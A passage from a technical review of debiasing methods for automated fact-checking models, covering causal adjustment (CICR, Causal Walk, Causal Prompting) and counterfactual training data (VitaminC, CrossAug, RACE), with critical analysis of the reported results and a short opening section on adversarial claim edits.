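Softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities. Suppose there are two labels, and the score is SUPPORTS' lead over REFUTES. If one value of the confounder gives a lead of 4 and another gives −2, the probabilities of SUPPORTS are 98% and 12%, which average 55%. The approximation averages the leads first, and the average lead of 1 gives a probability of 73%. With leads of 1.2 and 0.8, both calculations give 73%. The approximation is therefore good when the confounder hardly changes the score and poor when it changes the score a lot.

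*CouCE* (2026) applies the shortcut outside fact-checking and argues that it is justified because the score is nearly linear in the confounder. When the score is linear, a program can average the confounder's vectors instead of the scores. The error in the example remains, because it comes from the softmax.

Tian and colleagues report that CICR keeps its accuracy on ordinary data. In later experiments by Zhang and colleagues, it scored 79.3% on FEVER, about three points below plain BERT, though they may have used different training settings.

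### Causal Walk: a path through the evidence as mediator

Zhang and colleagues argue that the biases in multi-sentence evidence are too varied to list, which rules out back-door adjustment. Their method, Causal Walk, uses front-door adjustment with the verifier's reasoning path as the mediator.

One of their examples is the claim that Shands Hospital in Gainesville, Florida, has confirmed its first coronavirus case. One sentence of evidence places the hospital in the University of Florida Health network. Another quotes the network's communications team saying it has no cases. A verifier should connect the two and answer REFUTES, but it can reach the same answer from a third sentence, the recurring one about flagged posts.

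Causal Walk treats the claim and each evidence sentence as nodes in a fully connected graph. BERT produces a vector for the claim and one for each evidence sentence, which it encodes together with the claim. A graph network then updates each vector with information from the others.

A small network scores every possible step from one sentence to another, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A path starts at the claim, and its probability is the product of its steps:

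P(r|G) = P(claim → first sentence) × P(first → second sentence) × …

If the step from the claim to the communications team's statement has a probability of 0.5, and the step from there to the sentence about the hospital network has a probability of 0.4, the two-step path has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The actual paths have five steps. Twenty sentences already allow well over a million such paths, so the model keeps only the three most probable ones that its search finds.

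These path probabilities can be used directly as P(r|do(G)), by step 2 of the derivation. Zhang and colleagues reach this result through a faulty equation, which sets P(r|G) equal to the average of P(r|G, l) over the labels, with each label l weighted by its overall frequency P(l). In the example with "did not", that average gives a 49% probability of a conflict, when the true figure is 60%. The correct weights would be P(l|G), but the adjustment doesn't need an average over labels, and their conclusion still follows from their graph.

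The model then has to estimate P(L|do(r)). A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, turns each path into a single vector x_r. Step 3 requires an average over all possible inputs, which Zhang and colleagues approximate with a set of representative vectors. For each label, they group the vectors of the training inputs into five clusters and store the cluster centres in what they call a confounder dictionary. Despite the name, its entries represent inputs and not the hidden factor U, because step 3 blocks the influence of U by holding the input fixed.

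The score for each label is

W_r · x_r + α · W_g · (average of the dictionary)

where W_r and W_g are learned weights and α is 0.1. A softmax converts the scores to probabilities, using the same shortcut as CICR, and the final verdict adds up the results for the three paths in proportion to their probabilities. Training uses the verdict labels twice, once for this final output and once for the verdicts that the paths give without the dictionary.

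### Results on PolitiHop and FEVER

In *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims*, Ostrowski, Arora and colleagues (2020) built PolitiHop from claims and evidence in PolitiFact articles. They also made the adversarial version by replacing the irrelevant sentences with sentences from other articles that mention the same people or organisations. Zhang and colleagues made the hard version by having GPT-4 write misleading evidence about similar but different claims.

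CICR rebuilt with Causal Walk's graph network is the best competing method in every row below, though a rebuilt CLEVER ties with it on the original PolitiHop.

| Test set | Causal Walk | Best rival | Causal Walk without the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiHop | 80.0% | 78.0% | 77.0% |
| Adversarial PolitiHop | 79.0% | 77.5% | 78.0% |
| Hard PolitiHop | 79.0% | 76.5% | 77.0% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 87.4% | 87.9% |
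| FEVER, more than two pieces of evidence | 92.9% | 91.5% | 90.7% |

The leads on the three versions of PolitiHop could easily be due to chance. The test set has only 200 claims, so the leads amount to four, three and five claims. An 80% score on 200 claims has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and Zhang and colleagues report one figure per method, without repeated runs.

Ostrowski and colleagues report that always answering "false" gets 75% of the test claims right, so Causal Walk's 80% is only ten claims better. In their own experiments, adding training data improved accuracy by at least as much. Transformer-XH, a graph-based verifier without debiasing, scored 75.5% when trained on PolitiHop alone, 80.5% after earlier training on Liar-Plus, and 83.0% when they also added FEVER.

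FEVER is far larger, so the 2.3 points that the intervention adds there are less likely to be noise. But the cues still predict the labels in FEVER's development set, so a method that removes them would probably lose accuracy on it. The gain may instead come from the extra information or flexibility that the dictionary gives the classifier. Replacing CICR's original encoder with the graph network had a larger effect than the intervention, raising its FEVER score from 79.3% to 87.4%.

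The symmetric version of PolitiHop tests debiasing more directly, because random guessing would score 50%. Causal Walk scored 57.0%, about five points ahead of CLEVER and CICR. When the original and new claims shared one merged set of evidence, it scored 54.1%, less than a point ahead of CLEVER. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 342 examples, which would put Causal Walk ahead of CLEVER by 17 examples in the first test and three in the second. MuPlon later did better on both versions.

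Before adding the new claims, Zhang and colleagues scored the models on adversarial PolitiHop claims labelled SUPPORTS or REFUTES. Causal Walk scored 88.3%, slightly below the undefended verifier GEAR at 89.5%. These scores are consistent with a test set of 171 claims, and figures from Ostrowski and colleagues suggest that about 150 of those are false. Always answering REFUTES would therefore score about 88%. Most of what looked like multi-step reasoning on the original claims may have been a preference for the more common label, which no longer helped on the balanced set.

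### Testing the theoretical guarantee

Zhang and colleagues describe causal methods as having a theoretical guarantee. The front-door formula is a theorem, but its guarantee applies to a verifier only if the verifier meets the theorem's conditions.

Those conditions matter only if there is confounding to remove, which causal adjustment assumes. G was a single feature in the examples above, the presence of "did not", but in Causal Walk it is the complete text of the claim and evidence. Since FEVER's annotators chose labels by reading the claim and Wikipedia, the text should determine the label, apart from labelling errors, regardless of the habits that shaped the wording. If it does, P(L|G) and P(L|do(G)) are the same. The bias then arises because a network trained on limited data approximates P(L|G) poorly, and causal adjustment is not an obvious remedy for that.

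The path R must also be free of the hidden factor's direct influence. After training, Causal Walk computes the path from the text alone, so this condition seems to hold. But the formula also requires the path to influence the label, and the dataset's labels existed before the model computed any path. If R instead means the human annotators' reasoning, it can influence the label, but the annotators' habits may also shape that reasoning, and the model does not observe it. *Robust Egocentric Referring Video Object Segmentation via Dual-Modal Causal Intervention* (2025), which uses front-door adjustment on video, declares its mediator independent of the confounder "by design", but this independence is an assumption about the world that a network's design cannot make true.

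The way the model is trained is also a practical reason for doubt. It learns which paths to prefer from the verdict labels, so if the sentence about flagged posts predicts REFUTES, training makes paths through that sentence more probable. When Zhang and colleagues also trained the paths on evidence marked by humans, accuracy fell from 80% to 78% on PolitiHop and from 90.2% to 89.5% on FEVER. They suggest that this supervision concentrates the probability on too few paths. Another possibility is that the paths that best predict labels differ from those a person would follow.

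The path also does not carry the whole effect of the input, because sentences outside it can affect the verdict. The recurrent network that reads the path starts from a summary of all the evidence, and the graph network has already mixed information from every sentence into every other. Every path also begins with the claim, so a cue such as "did not" reaches the classifier as part of the mediator, and front-door adjustment does not remove it.

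For the averaging in step 3, the formula weights each input by its overall frequency P(g), which does not depend on the path. With those weights and Causal Walk's linear score, the dictionary term would be the same for every claim, so it would add a constant to each label's score. An ordinary classifier can learn that constant without any causal theory.

Causal Walk avoids this by making the average depend on the path. It gives more weight to cluster centres that resemble the path, and to the label that the path already suggests. That departs from the formula, and in the extreme case it undoes the adjustment. If the weights equalled P(g|r), the frequency of each input among examples with that path, the sum would be

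Σ_g P(L|r, g) · P(g|r) = P(L|r)

which is the ordinary, unadjusted probability. In the example with "did not", a conflict would then give REFUTES 78% instead of the adjusted 75%. Causal Walk's weights are learned and need not match P(g|r), but no result shows that they come closer to P(g).

The case for Causal Walk depends on its measured scores. On PolitiHop, these are too close to competing methods' scores to be conclusive, though Causal Walk may still be a good verifier.

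### When the label shapes the text

The causal graphs in CICR and Causal Walk don't represent text that people wrote to fit a label. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows that the right correction depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

They call a model counterfactually invariant to a factor Z if changing Z, and whatever in the text depends on it, never changes the prediction. Nobody can observe both versions of a naturally occurring text, so they derive patterns that an invariant model must show in ordinary data:

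- If the text causes the label, and a hidden common cause links Z to the label, predictions must be independent of Z.
- If the label causes the text, predictions must be independent of Z among examples with the same label.

The two requirements generally conflict. For example, if false claims contain more negations than true ones, a perfect verifier predicts REFUTES more often for claims with negations, which violates the first requirement but satisfies the second.

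Veitch and colleagues turned each condition into a training penalty and applied it to BERT. One test used MNLI, a natural language inference dataset in which negations often accompany the label "contradiction". Annotators wrote its sentences to match an assigned label, so the label caused the text. The penalty applied within each label greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and negation, but slightly lowered overall accuracy. The other penalty brought no improvement. On product reviews in which the product's category shaped the text, the penalty that didn't match the data's causal structure made the model more sensitive to changes in sentiment words that should not have affected its predictions.

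Fact-checking data fits neither case neatly. In FEVER, the text came before the label, but the writers were often trying to produce a false claim. PolitiHop takes its evidence from articles in which journalists explained a verdict. The verdict therefore influenced the evidence, which is the opposite direction to the arrow in Causal Walk's graph, even though PolitiHop's annotators later chose their own labels from the text.

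Veitch and colleagues point out that, even with the correct choice, a model can satisfy the pattern across a dataset and still change its answer when someone edits Z in one text. They regard this gap as a basic limit of observational data. Their theory also requires a measured Z, or a proxy for it, whereas CICR and Causal Walk are meant for factors that nobody can name.

### Front-door adjustment by prompting

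Developers often cannot retrain a large language model or see its internal scores. *Causal Prompting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies front-door adjustment through prompts alone. The mediator is the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before its answer.

The method first asks the model the same question many times, with settings that encourage varied reasoning. A separate encoder turns each chain of reasoning into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups similar chains. The chain nearest the centre of each cluster represents that cluster, and the cluster's share of all chains is the estimate of P(r|do(G)). If 12 of 20 chains fall into one cluster, its representative has an estimated probability of 0.6.

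Estimating P(L|do(r)) would again require an average over all possible inputs. Causal Prompting instead searches the training set for worked examples whose reasoning resembles the representative chain, and shows the model a wrong and a corrected chain for each. The model then improves its own chain and gives an answer. It does this several times for each representative chain, and a weighted vote decides the final answer. Because the examples depend on the chain, this average differs from the formula in the same way as Causal Walk's.

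Zhang and colleagues' main assumption is that the hidden factor does not influence the chain of thought. They say they leave this influence out "to simplify" the graph, because models often reason correctly at first and go wrong in the last step. Yet they also show biased text leading models to write incoherent chains, which is the influence they leave out. They also cite earlier findings that a model's answer does not always follow from its written reasoning. If a model reaches its verdict another way, the chain does not carry the whole effect, and correcting the chain may leave the verdict biased.

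They report strong results on seven language datasets with both open and closed models. Sampling several chains, voting and showing corrected examples could all improve accuracy without removing any confounding, so these results alone do not confirm the causal account.

Researchers still use the same tools in other fields. *Debiased Multimodal Personality Understanding through Dual Causal Intervention* (2026) uses one dictionary for the mediator and another for the inputs, with the same averaging shortcut. Unlike Causal Walk, it averages over the inputs and the mediator separately, as the front-door formula requires.

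## Counterfactual training: examples in which a small change flips the verdict

Causal adjustment tries to correct for how people produced the training data without changing the data. Counterfactual training adds pairs of nearly identical examples that have different correct verdicts, so a verifier can get both right only by using the small difference between them.

### One claim and two versions of its evidence

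*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) gives the example claim "Less than 90,000 people live in Beaverton, Oregon". One version of the evidence refutes the claim by putting the population at 91,757, while another supports it with a figure of 86,205.

Suppose a claim-only model gives SUPPORTS a probability of q. If the training data contains only the first version, the model's loss is −log(1 − q), and it can bring this close to zero by learning to reject the claim on sight. With both versions, the loss is

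−log q − log(1 − q)

This is smallest at q = ½, where it equals 2 log 2, or about 1.39, and no cue in the claim can lower it further. A verifier that reads the evidence can do better, but only by using the population figure, because the two inputs are otherwise the same.

A model could still use the evidence alone as a cue, since the figure 91,757 always appears with REFUTES. A second claim, that more than 90,000 people live in Beaverton, has the opposite label from the first claim for each version of the evidence. Adding it completes the set of four claim-evidence pairs used in the symmetric test set.

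Counterfactual pairs weaken a cue in the rest of the training data but do not cancel it. If 83 of 100 claims containing "did not" are labeled REFUTES, adding 100 balanced pairs with the same phrase lowers the share to 183 of 300, or 61%.

A paraphrase also changes the text slightly, but it keeps the verdict. Paraphrases such as "Fewer than 90,000 people live in Beaverton" train a verifier to ignore differences in wording, whereas counterfactual pairs train it to respond to differences in fact. People choose adversarial examples because a model fails on them, and the correct verdict may or may not differ from the original's. A counterfactual pair depends only on the correct verdicts, so people can write one without a model to attack.

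### VitaminC: pairs from Wikipedia revisions

Wikipedia's editors produce many such pairs when they revise articles. To build VitaminC, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay collected about 200 million revisions, and a BERT classifier picked out about 305,000 sentence edits that looked like factual changes. Annotators confirmed 107,056 of them. For each, other annotators wrote two claims where possible, one that only the old sentence supports and one that only the new sentence does. They avoided copying phrases from the evidence, so that shared words would not give away the label.

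This produced 325,724 claim-evidence pairs. Annotators made another 163,180 by rewriting evidence from FEVER, using the same method as the symmetric test set. A claim-only classifier trained on the pairs from real revisions scored 50%, no better than always answering SUPPORTS.

The table gives accuracy for the larger of two ALBERT models, which are versions of BERT with fewer parameters. The last column is the share of FEVER claims for which the model's verdict changed when the evidence was changed to contradict it. MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, is the comparison because it adds data without the paired design.

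| Training data | FEVER | VitaminC, real revisions | Symmetric set | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.5% | 58.6% | 87.1% | 64.6% |
| FEVER and MNLI | 96.8% | 61.2% | 89.8% | 70.4% |
| VitaminC | 76.0% | 88.6% | 94.8% | 89.6% |
| VitaminC and FEVER | 96.1% | 88.9% | 94.8% | 90.9% |

Adding VitaminC to FEVER made the model far more responsive to the evidence and lowered its FEVER score by only 0.4 points. In a separate experiment, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay held the training set at 100,000 examples and found that the model did better on the symmetric set and Adversarial FEVER as the share from VitaminC grew, so the amount of data does not explain the improvement.

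The symmetric score is partly due to training on similar examples, since a third of VitaminC was built the same way as the symmetric test set. Results on other data are therefore more informative. A model trained only on VitaminC scored 79% on MNLI, an inference dataset, compared with 38% for one trained only on FEVER. On ANLI, a harder inference dataset, adding VitaminC to FEVER in training raised accuracy only from 36% to 40%.

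VitaminC's coverage reflects what Wikipedia's editors change. In a sample of 100 claims from real revisions, 48 were about quantities. About 15% of all claims from real revisions concern COVID-19. The rewritten FEVER evidence adds more claims about people and other named things.

### CrossAug: generating the missing examples

Annotators are expensive, and most datasets have no revision history. Lee, Won and colleagues (2021), in *CrossAug*, generate the missing examples automatically from a claim and the evidence that supports it. Take the claim that *Little Miss Sunshine* "was filmed over 30 days", with evidence containing the same phrase. A language model first rewrites the claim so that it becomes false, for example by changing the phrase to "less than 10 days". A word search then finds the original phrase in the evidence and makes the same change there. Crossing the old and new texts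 gives four examples:

| | Evidence: over 30 days | Evidence: less than 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: over 30 days | SUPPORTS | REFUTES |
| Claim: less than 10 days | REFUTES | SUPPORTS |

The search works only when the words match. The Beaverton evidence gives a population but doesn't contain the phrase "less than 90,000", so a word search would find nothing to replace.

Lee and colleagues report, in results published with their code, that CrossAug raised accuracy on the symmetric set from 59.1% to 68.2%, while a product of experts reached 63.9%. CrossAug lowered accuracy on FEVER's development set by 1.4 points. Its advantage over the product of experts did not extend to FM2, whose claims come from a game. CrossAug raised accuracy there from 41.2% to 45.2%, while the product of experts reached 47.4%.

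### RACE: claims that need several passages

Changing one phrase is often not enough when a claim depends on several pieces of evidence. HoVer, a dataset built for such cases, includes the claim that the 1997 CART Rookie of the Year drives a Ford Fusion in NASCAR. One passage identifies Patrick Carpentier as the rookie, and another describes him driving the Ford Fusion. His name is not in the claim, but changing it in only one passage would break the link between the two passages.

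Zhu, Si and colleagues (2023), in *EXPLAIN, EDIT, GENERATE*, propose a method called RACE that edits the passages together. It has four stages:

1. An explanation model marks the sentences and words in the evidence that determine the verdict.
2. If the evidence supports the claim, an editor replaces marked dates, places and numbers with others from the dataset, or swaps people or organisations between passages. It makes each change everywhere the name or number appears. A verifier then checks that the edited evidence refutes the original claim.
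3. A text generator writes ten claims that the edited evidence should support, using at least one marked name or number from each passage. If the original claim was false, the generator works from the unedited evidence.
4. The verifier discards new claims whose verdict against the original evidence has not flipped. RACE keeps the remaining claim that is closest to the original in meaning and in the names it mentions.

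Zhu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on HoVer's 18,171 examples, both alone and with each method's additions. CrossAug added about 11,000 examples, ChatGPT 6,000 and this version of RACE 8,700.

| Test set | No additions | CrossAug | ChatGPT | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer | 82.6% | 82.3% | 80.1% | 83.2% |
| FEVER | 76.7% | 65.9% | 77.8% | 75.1% |
| FEVEROUS (Wikipedia text and tables) | 69.4% | 70.1% | 69.0% | 70.5% |
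| PolitiHop (politics) | 48.7% | 54.6% | 44.5% | 52.9% |
| SciFact (science) | 62.8% | 58.0% | 60.6% | 65.4% |
| HealthVer (health) | 55.0% | 49.2% | 51.8% | 55.4% |
| PubHealth (health) | 53.0% | 39.2% | 45.0% | 53.5% |
| FM2 | 61.5% | 56.1% | 50.7% | 62.2% |
| VitaminC | 67.1% | 61.7% | 68.1% | 66.5% |

RACE improves scores by about 0.9 points on average across the nine sets. Its largest gains are on PolitiHop and SciFact. The scores there are consistent with test sets of 119 and 188 claims, so each gain amounts to five claims. A version with a larger generator lost both gains but gained 3.6 points on PubHealth. Zhu and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary between runs.

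The harm from the other methods is clearer. CrossAug lowered accuracy by 11 points on FEVER and 14 on PubHealth. This may be due less to its design than to how this experiment had to use it. CrossAug starts only from supported claims, and Zhu and colleagues say the methods they compared with RACE failed to produce edited evidence for HoVer. The added examples therefore filled only the lower left cell of CrossAug's grid, and every new claim was labeled REFUTES. Without matching SUPPORTS examples, any pattern in the generated claims becomes a new cue for REFUTES.

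### Removing evidence that the verdict needs

A small change to the evidence can also make it insufficient to judge the claim. The sentence "It was discovered in 1935 by Arthur Jeffrey Dempster" refutes the claim that Dempster discovered uranium-235 in 2005. Without "in 1935", the correct verdict is NOT ENOUGH INFO. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) make such pairs by deleting whole sentences or optional parts of sentences, such as dates, numbers and subordinate clauses, while keeping the text grammatical.

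Evidence can still be sufficient after a deletion, so they use three models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, to choose the labels. When they train one, they add a shortened passage as NOT ENOUGH INFO only if the other two both give that verdict. They also take another sentence from the same document that shares many words with the claim and add it to the full evidence, keeping the original label. They use the same sentence alone as another NOT ENOUGH INFO example, which discourages the model from treating shared words as support.

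The test set, SufficientFacts, contains 3,000 shortened passages that people judged. All three models had given the correct verdict on the full evidence. The table gives RoBERTa's macro-F1 (0 to 100) before and after the new examples were added to its training data.

| Dataset | Ordinary test, before | Ordinary test, after | SufficientFacts, before | SufficientFacts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
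| FEVER | 88.7 | 89.2 | 59.1 | 69.6 |
| HoVer | 83.4 | 83.7 | 64.8 | 77.1 |
| VitaminC | 85.0 | 85.7 | 69.1 | 75.8 |

Unlike most defences, this one did not lower accuracy on ordinary tests. The largest gain by a single model on SufficientFacts was BERT's, from 58.2 to 75.0 on the HoVer portion. Using the same examples instead to push apart the model's internal representations of sufficient and insufficient evidence usually helped less.

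The training also made BERT rely less on the claim alone. Without any evidence, BERT gave a verdict on 36% of the HoVer cases in SufficientFacts before the training and on fewer than 1% afterwards. Deng and colleagues later found the same kind of unsupported verdict in fine-tuned Llama, whose training had included no NOT ENOUGH INFO examples.

When Atanasova and colleagues replaced the evidence with passages about other claims, RoBERTa's accuracy at recognising these passages as insufficient rose from 81.9% to 94.7% on FEVER, but ALBERT's fell from 80.7% to 75.7% on VitaminC. Some shortcuts also remained. RoBERTa still rejected the claim "The Times is a website" when given no evidence, which Atanasova and colleagues attribute to stored knowledge.

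### Wrong labels in machine-made pairs

If an edit fails to flip the correct verdict, the new example has the wrong label. A verifier trained on that example learns to reject a claim that the evidence supports or accept one that the evidence refutes.

Zhu and colleagues ran a RoBERTa verifier on the new claims to estimate how often the verdict had flipped as intended. Its verdict matched the intended label for 31% of CrossAug's claims, 42% of ChatGPT's and 95% of RACE's. If the 31% is accurate, about 7,500 of the examples CrossAug added to HoVer had the wrong label.

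The comparison favours RACE because its last stage had already removed claims that a similar verifier, also trained on HoVer, did not classify as flipped. Before that stage, RACE's figure was 84%, which is a fairer comparison and still much higher than the other methods' figures. The verifier makes mistakes, so the true rates for all the methods are uncertain. Three postgraduate students who rated 60 sets of claims also preferred RACE's overall, but they agreed with one another only moderately.

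RACE's edits are often not small. One original claim is about a 1994 British romantic comedy in which Charlotte Coleman played Scarlett. In RACE's version, Marmalade Atkins, a character Coleman played as a child, directs a 1948 film in which the songwriter Reg Presley plays Coleman. The evidence doesn't support the new claim, but a verifier could reject it for half a dozen reasons, so training on it teaches the verifier little about which detail matters.

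Filtering with existing models produces cleaner labels but removes difficult examples. When all three of Atanasova and colleagues' models classified a shortened passage as insufficient, annotators agreed in 972 of 1,000 cases. Annotators also found the passage insufficient in 823 of 1,000 cases where the models disagreed, and in 430 of 1,000 where all three classified it as sufficient. A filter that keeps only passages all three models classify as insufficient leaves out the other two groups, which include the cases where models fail to detect missing information.

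Human labels are also imperfect. When three more annotators labelled 2,000 VitaminC pairs, their agreement with one another and with the original labels was 0.71, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Language models as writers and learners

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3 and ChatGPT did poorly at writing counterfactual pairs, mostly adding "not" or substituting an opposite. When edited evidence conflicted with what a language model had stored, the model often wrote something irrelevant or failed to produce a claim. This is a particular problem for counterfactual pairs, which need evidence that contradicts the real world. The experiments used GPT-3 and an early version of ChatGPT with simple prompts, so the results are weak evidence of what current models could do.

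Lu and Liu (2024), in *Mining the Explainability and Generalization*, use RACE's pairs to train the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model, as the verifier. They also have Llama 2 write explanations for each claim and its evidence, some for the correct label and some for the wrong one. They then teach the model to favour the correct explanations with direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred text more probable relative to a rejected one. Between a preferred and a rejected explanation, the claim and evidence stay the same and only the explanation and verdict change, so these are not counterfactual pairs in the sense above.

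The trained model scored 81.3% on HoVer. Preference training mattered much more than the RACE pairs. Replacing it with ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score to 58.0%, whereas leaving out the pairs lowered it only to 80.1%. Without explanations, the model scored slightly higher, at 82.7%, but could no longer explain its verdicts fluently. Wrong explanations of correct labels remain a problem. On claims that need three or four passages, Llama 2 wrote a reasonable explanation only 56% of the time, even when it had the correct label.

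Lu and Liu's model also transferred better than four conventional classifiers. After training on FEVEROUS, it scored 73.3% on HoVer, compared with 61% to 65% for the classifiers. All five models were trained on counterfactual data, so that data does not explain the difference.

### Fine-tuning on about 700 symmetric examples

Developers can also take a verifier already trained on FEVER and train it further on a small number of balanced examples. Thorne and Vlachos used about 700 from the development half of the symmetric set, less than 1% of the size of FEVER. Further training can overwrite what the verifier learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. To limit it, they use elastic weight consolidation, which makes it costly to change the parameters that matter most for the original task:

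loss = L_new + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

L_new is the ordinary loss on the new examples, θᵢ is a parameter's current value and θᵢ\* is its value after training on FEVER. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the verifier's predictions on FEVER are to that parameter. Thorne and Vlachos estimate it by squaring the gradients on a sample of examples. They set λ to 10⁷, so moving a parameter by 0.001 adds 0.05 to the loss if Fᵢ is 0.01 but only 0.0005 if Fᵢ is 0.0001. The verifier therefore adapts mainly by changing parameters that have little effect on its FEVER predictions.

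The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

| Training | BERT, FEVER | BERT, symmetric | RoBERTa, FEVER | RoBERTa, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 86.9% | 74.8% | 88.1% | 78.3% |
| FEVER and new examples together | 86.9% | 79.2% | 88.1% | 87.0% |
| Fine-tuning afterwards | 78.8% | 87.1% | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| Fine-tuning with consolidation | 82.2% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 89.6% |

Plain fine-tuning raised BERT's accuracy by 12.3 points on the symmetric set but lowered it by 8.1 points on FEVER. With elastic weight consolidation, accuracy rose by 10.3 points on the symmetric set and fell by 4.7 on FEVER. Thorne and Vlachos also tried a penalty that treats all parameters as equally important, but it preserved less accuracy on FEVER than consolidation did.

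Mixing the new examples into the FEVER data did not hurt performance on FEVER. There were too few of them to help BERT much, but RoBERTa gained 8.7 points on the symmetric set. Fine-tuning RoBERTa with consolidation added only another 2.6 points there and lost 3.0 on FEVER, so mixing may be the better choice for RoBERTa unless the symmetric set matters more.

Part of the forgetting occurs because the new examples have only two of FEVER's three labels, so fine-tuning does not train the verifier to keep predicting NOT ENOUGH INFO. In an extreme case, Thorne and Vlachos fine-tuned a natural language inference model on examples about antonyms, all labelled "contradiction". The model scored almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but its accuracy on the original task fell to just above chance because it had learned to predict "contradiction" every time.

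### Edits that teach a verifier to ignore other facts

The main objection to counterfactual training is that models learn to use only the features that the writers of the pairs thought to change. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, argue that this can make a model perform worse than ordinary training would. In one of their examples, which describes two children eating, changing only "eating" to "drinking" flips the label. A model trained only on such pairs learns to rely on verbs and ignore everything else, including the number of children, so it fails when an edit changes "two" to "three".

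They show the effect in a simple linear model. Some features determine the label reliably, and others are spurious. Editing all the reliable features removes the spurious ones from the solution, as intended. Editing only some makes the rest look spurious too, because they stay the same when the label flips. Let a be the share of the reliable signal in the edited features. With the reliable and spurious signals equally strong, the average squared difference from the ideal model's predictions, once the spurious features stop predicting the label, works out as

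1/6 without counterfactual data, and (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)) with incomplete edits

Incomplete edits raise the error from 0.17 to 0.27 if a is 0.3, but reduce it to 0.06 if a is 0.8. They increase the error whenever a is below 0.5, according to these formulas. Joshi and He state a higher threshold, about 0.77, but the qualitative conclusion is the same.

They also tested RoBERTa on natural language inference, using pairs that crowdworkers wrote by editing existing examples. Each training set had 1,400 examples, and the table gives average accuracy over five runs for different kinds of edit.

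| Training data | Tested on replaced words | Tested on insertions | Tested on negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Pairs with replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Pairs with insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Training on each set of pairs improved accuracy on its own kind of edit and lowered it on the other two. Broader edits did better, and pairs in which crowdworkers had replaced whole phrases kept accuracy above or near the ordinary level on most tests. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, however, training on replaced words improved accuracy on every kind of edit, perhaps because most of that training set was still ordinary examples.

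*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang et al., 2020) compared counterfactual pairs with the same amount of ordinary data. Adding pairs improved accuracy on other datasets, but no more than adding ordinary examples did, and it sometimes made models less robust on tests designed to be difficult. Huang and colleagues see no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data if editing an example takes a crowdworker as long as writing a new one.

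Edits can also introduce cues. Joshi and He found that the crowdworkers' pairs strengthened two known biases in natural language inference, towards negation and towards shared words. Inserting "not" is an easy way to flip a label, so people tend to do it, as FEVER's annotators did.

### How far the objection applies to fact-checking

Natural language inference and claim verification use the same kind of model and almost the same labels, so the mechanism should carry over. Training a verifier on pairs that change only the team in claims about Magic Johnson would do little to teach it to check how many seasons he played. The results on HoVer are also consistent with the objection, since most of the added data lowered accuracy on other datasets.

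VitaminC is the best evidence that the objection does not apply to all counterfactual data. Its real revisions come from Wikipedia editors, who were not looking for the easiest way to flip a label. With the training set fixed at 100,000 examples, replacing some FEVER examples with VitaminC ones improved accuracy on the symmetric set and Adversarial FEVER. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found no advantage for counterfactual data at equal size. However, both test sets on which VitaminC helped target weaknesses of models trained on FEVER. On FEVER's test claims, the model trained only on VitaminC scored 20 points lower than the one trained on FEVER, so counterfactual pairs are safer as an addition to ordinary data than as a replacement.

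Completing all four cells keeps the edits from adding new cues to the claim. If a generator writes "not" into a false claim and the dataset also pairs that claim with evidence that supports it, the word appears equally often with each label. Completing the cells does not help with facts that nobody edited, which require more varied edits. Joshi and He found that accuracy on another dataset rose with the number of edit types, even when the training set stayed the same size.

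Xu and colleagues call data augmentation inflexible, and most methods do require someone to decide what to change. IBADR avoids this by using a weak model to steer its generator. On a natural language inference test of the shared-words shortcut, Wang and colleagues report 61.2% for BERT, 63.1% with generated examples but no steering, and 71.7% with steering. These results suggest that the steering matters more than the extra data.

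Huang and colleagues still consider counterfactual pairs useful for testing, and suggest that experts could direct crowdworkers to target particular shortcuts in training data. Joshi and He's experiment would be easy to repeat for fact-checking by training a verifier only on VitaminC revisions that change quantities and testing it on those that change names or events.

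## Edited claims and planted evidence: which attacks debiasing can resist

Researchers often present debiasing as protection against deliberate attacks. Liu and colleagues include re-weighting, counterfactual inference and causal intervention among the defences in their survey. Eight entries in their list, however, concern symmetric test sets, which show what a verifier relies on but would be of little use to someone trying to get a false claim past it.

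The argument that debiasing makes a verifier secure has three premises:

- Attacks succeed because they exploit spurious cues.
- Debiasing stops the verifier relying on those cues.
- Debiasing does not create a new weakness.

Attack results only partly support this argument. Some edited claims exploit cues, but many succeed because they require reasoning the system cannot do or keep it from finding the right page. Planted evidence works differently, and a verifier that follows its evidence closely may be more vulnerable to it.

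### What edited claims exploit

One claim in FEVER is that Phillip D'Antoni directed the film *Bullitt*. The evidence refutes it, because Peter Yates directed the film and D'Antoni produced it. Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, wrote 65 rules that turn such claims into new ones. One rule produces "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni", which is true but contains a negation. Another produces "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt", which is still false but has a less familiar form. The attacker needs only the public training data to find common sentence patterns. The accuracy of six systems fell by 11 to 29 points on the new claims.

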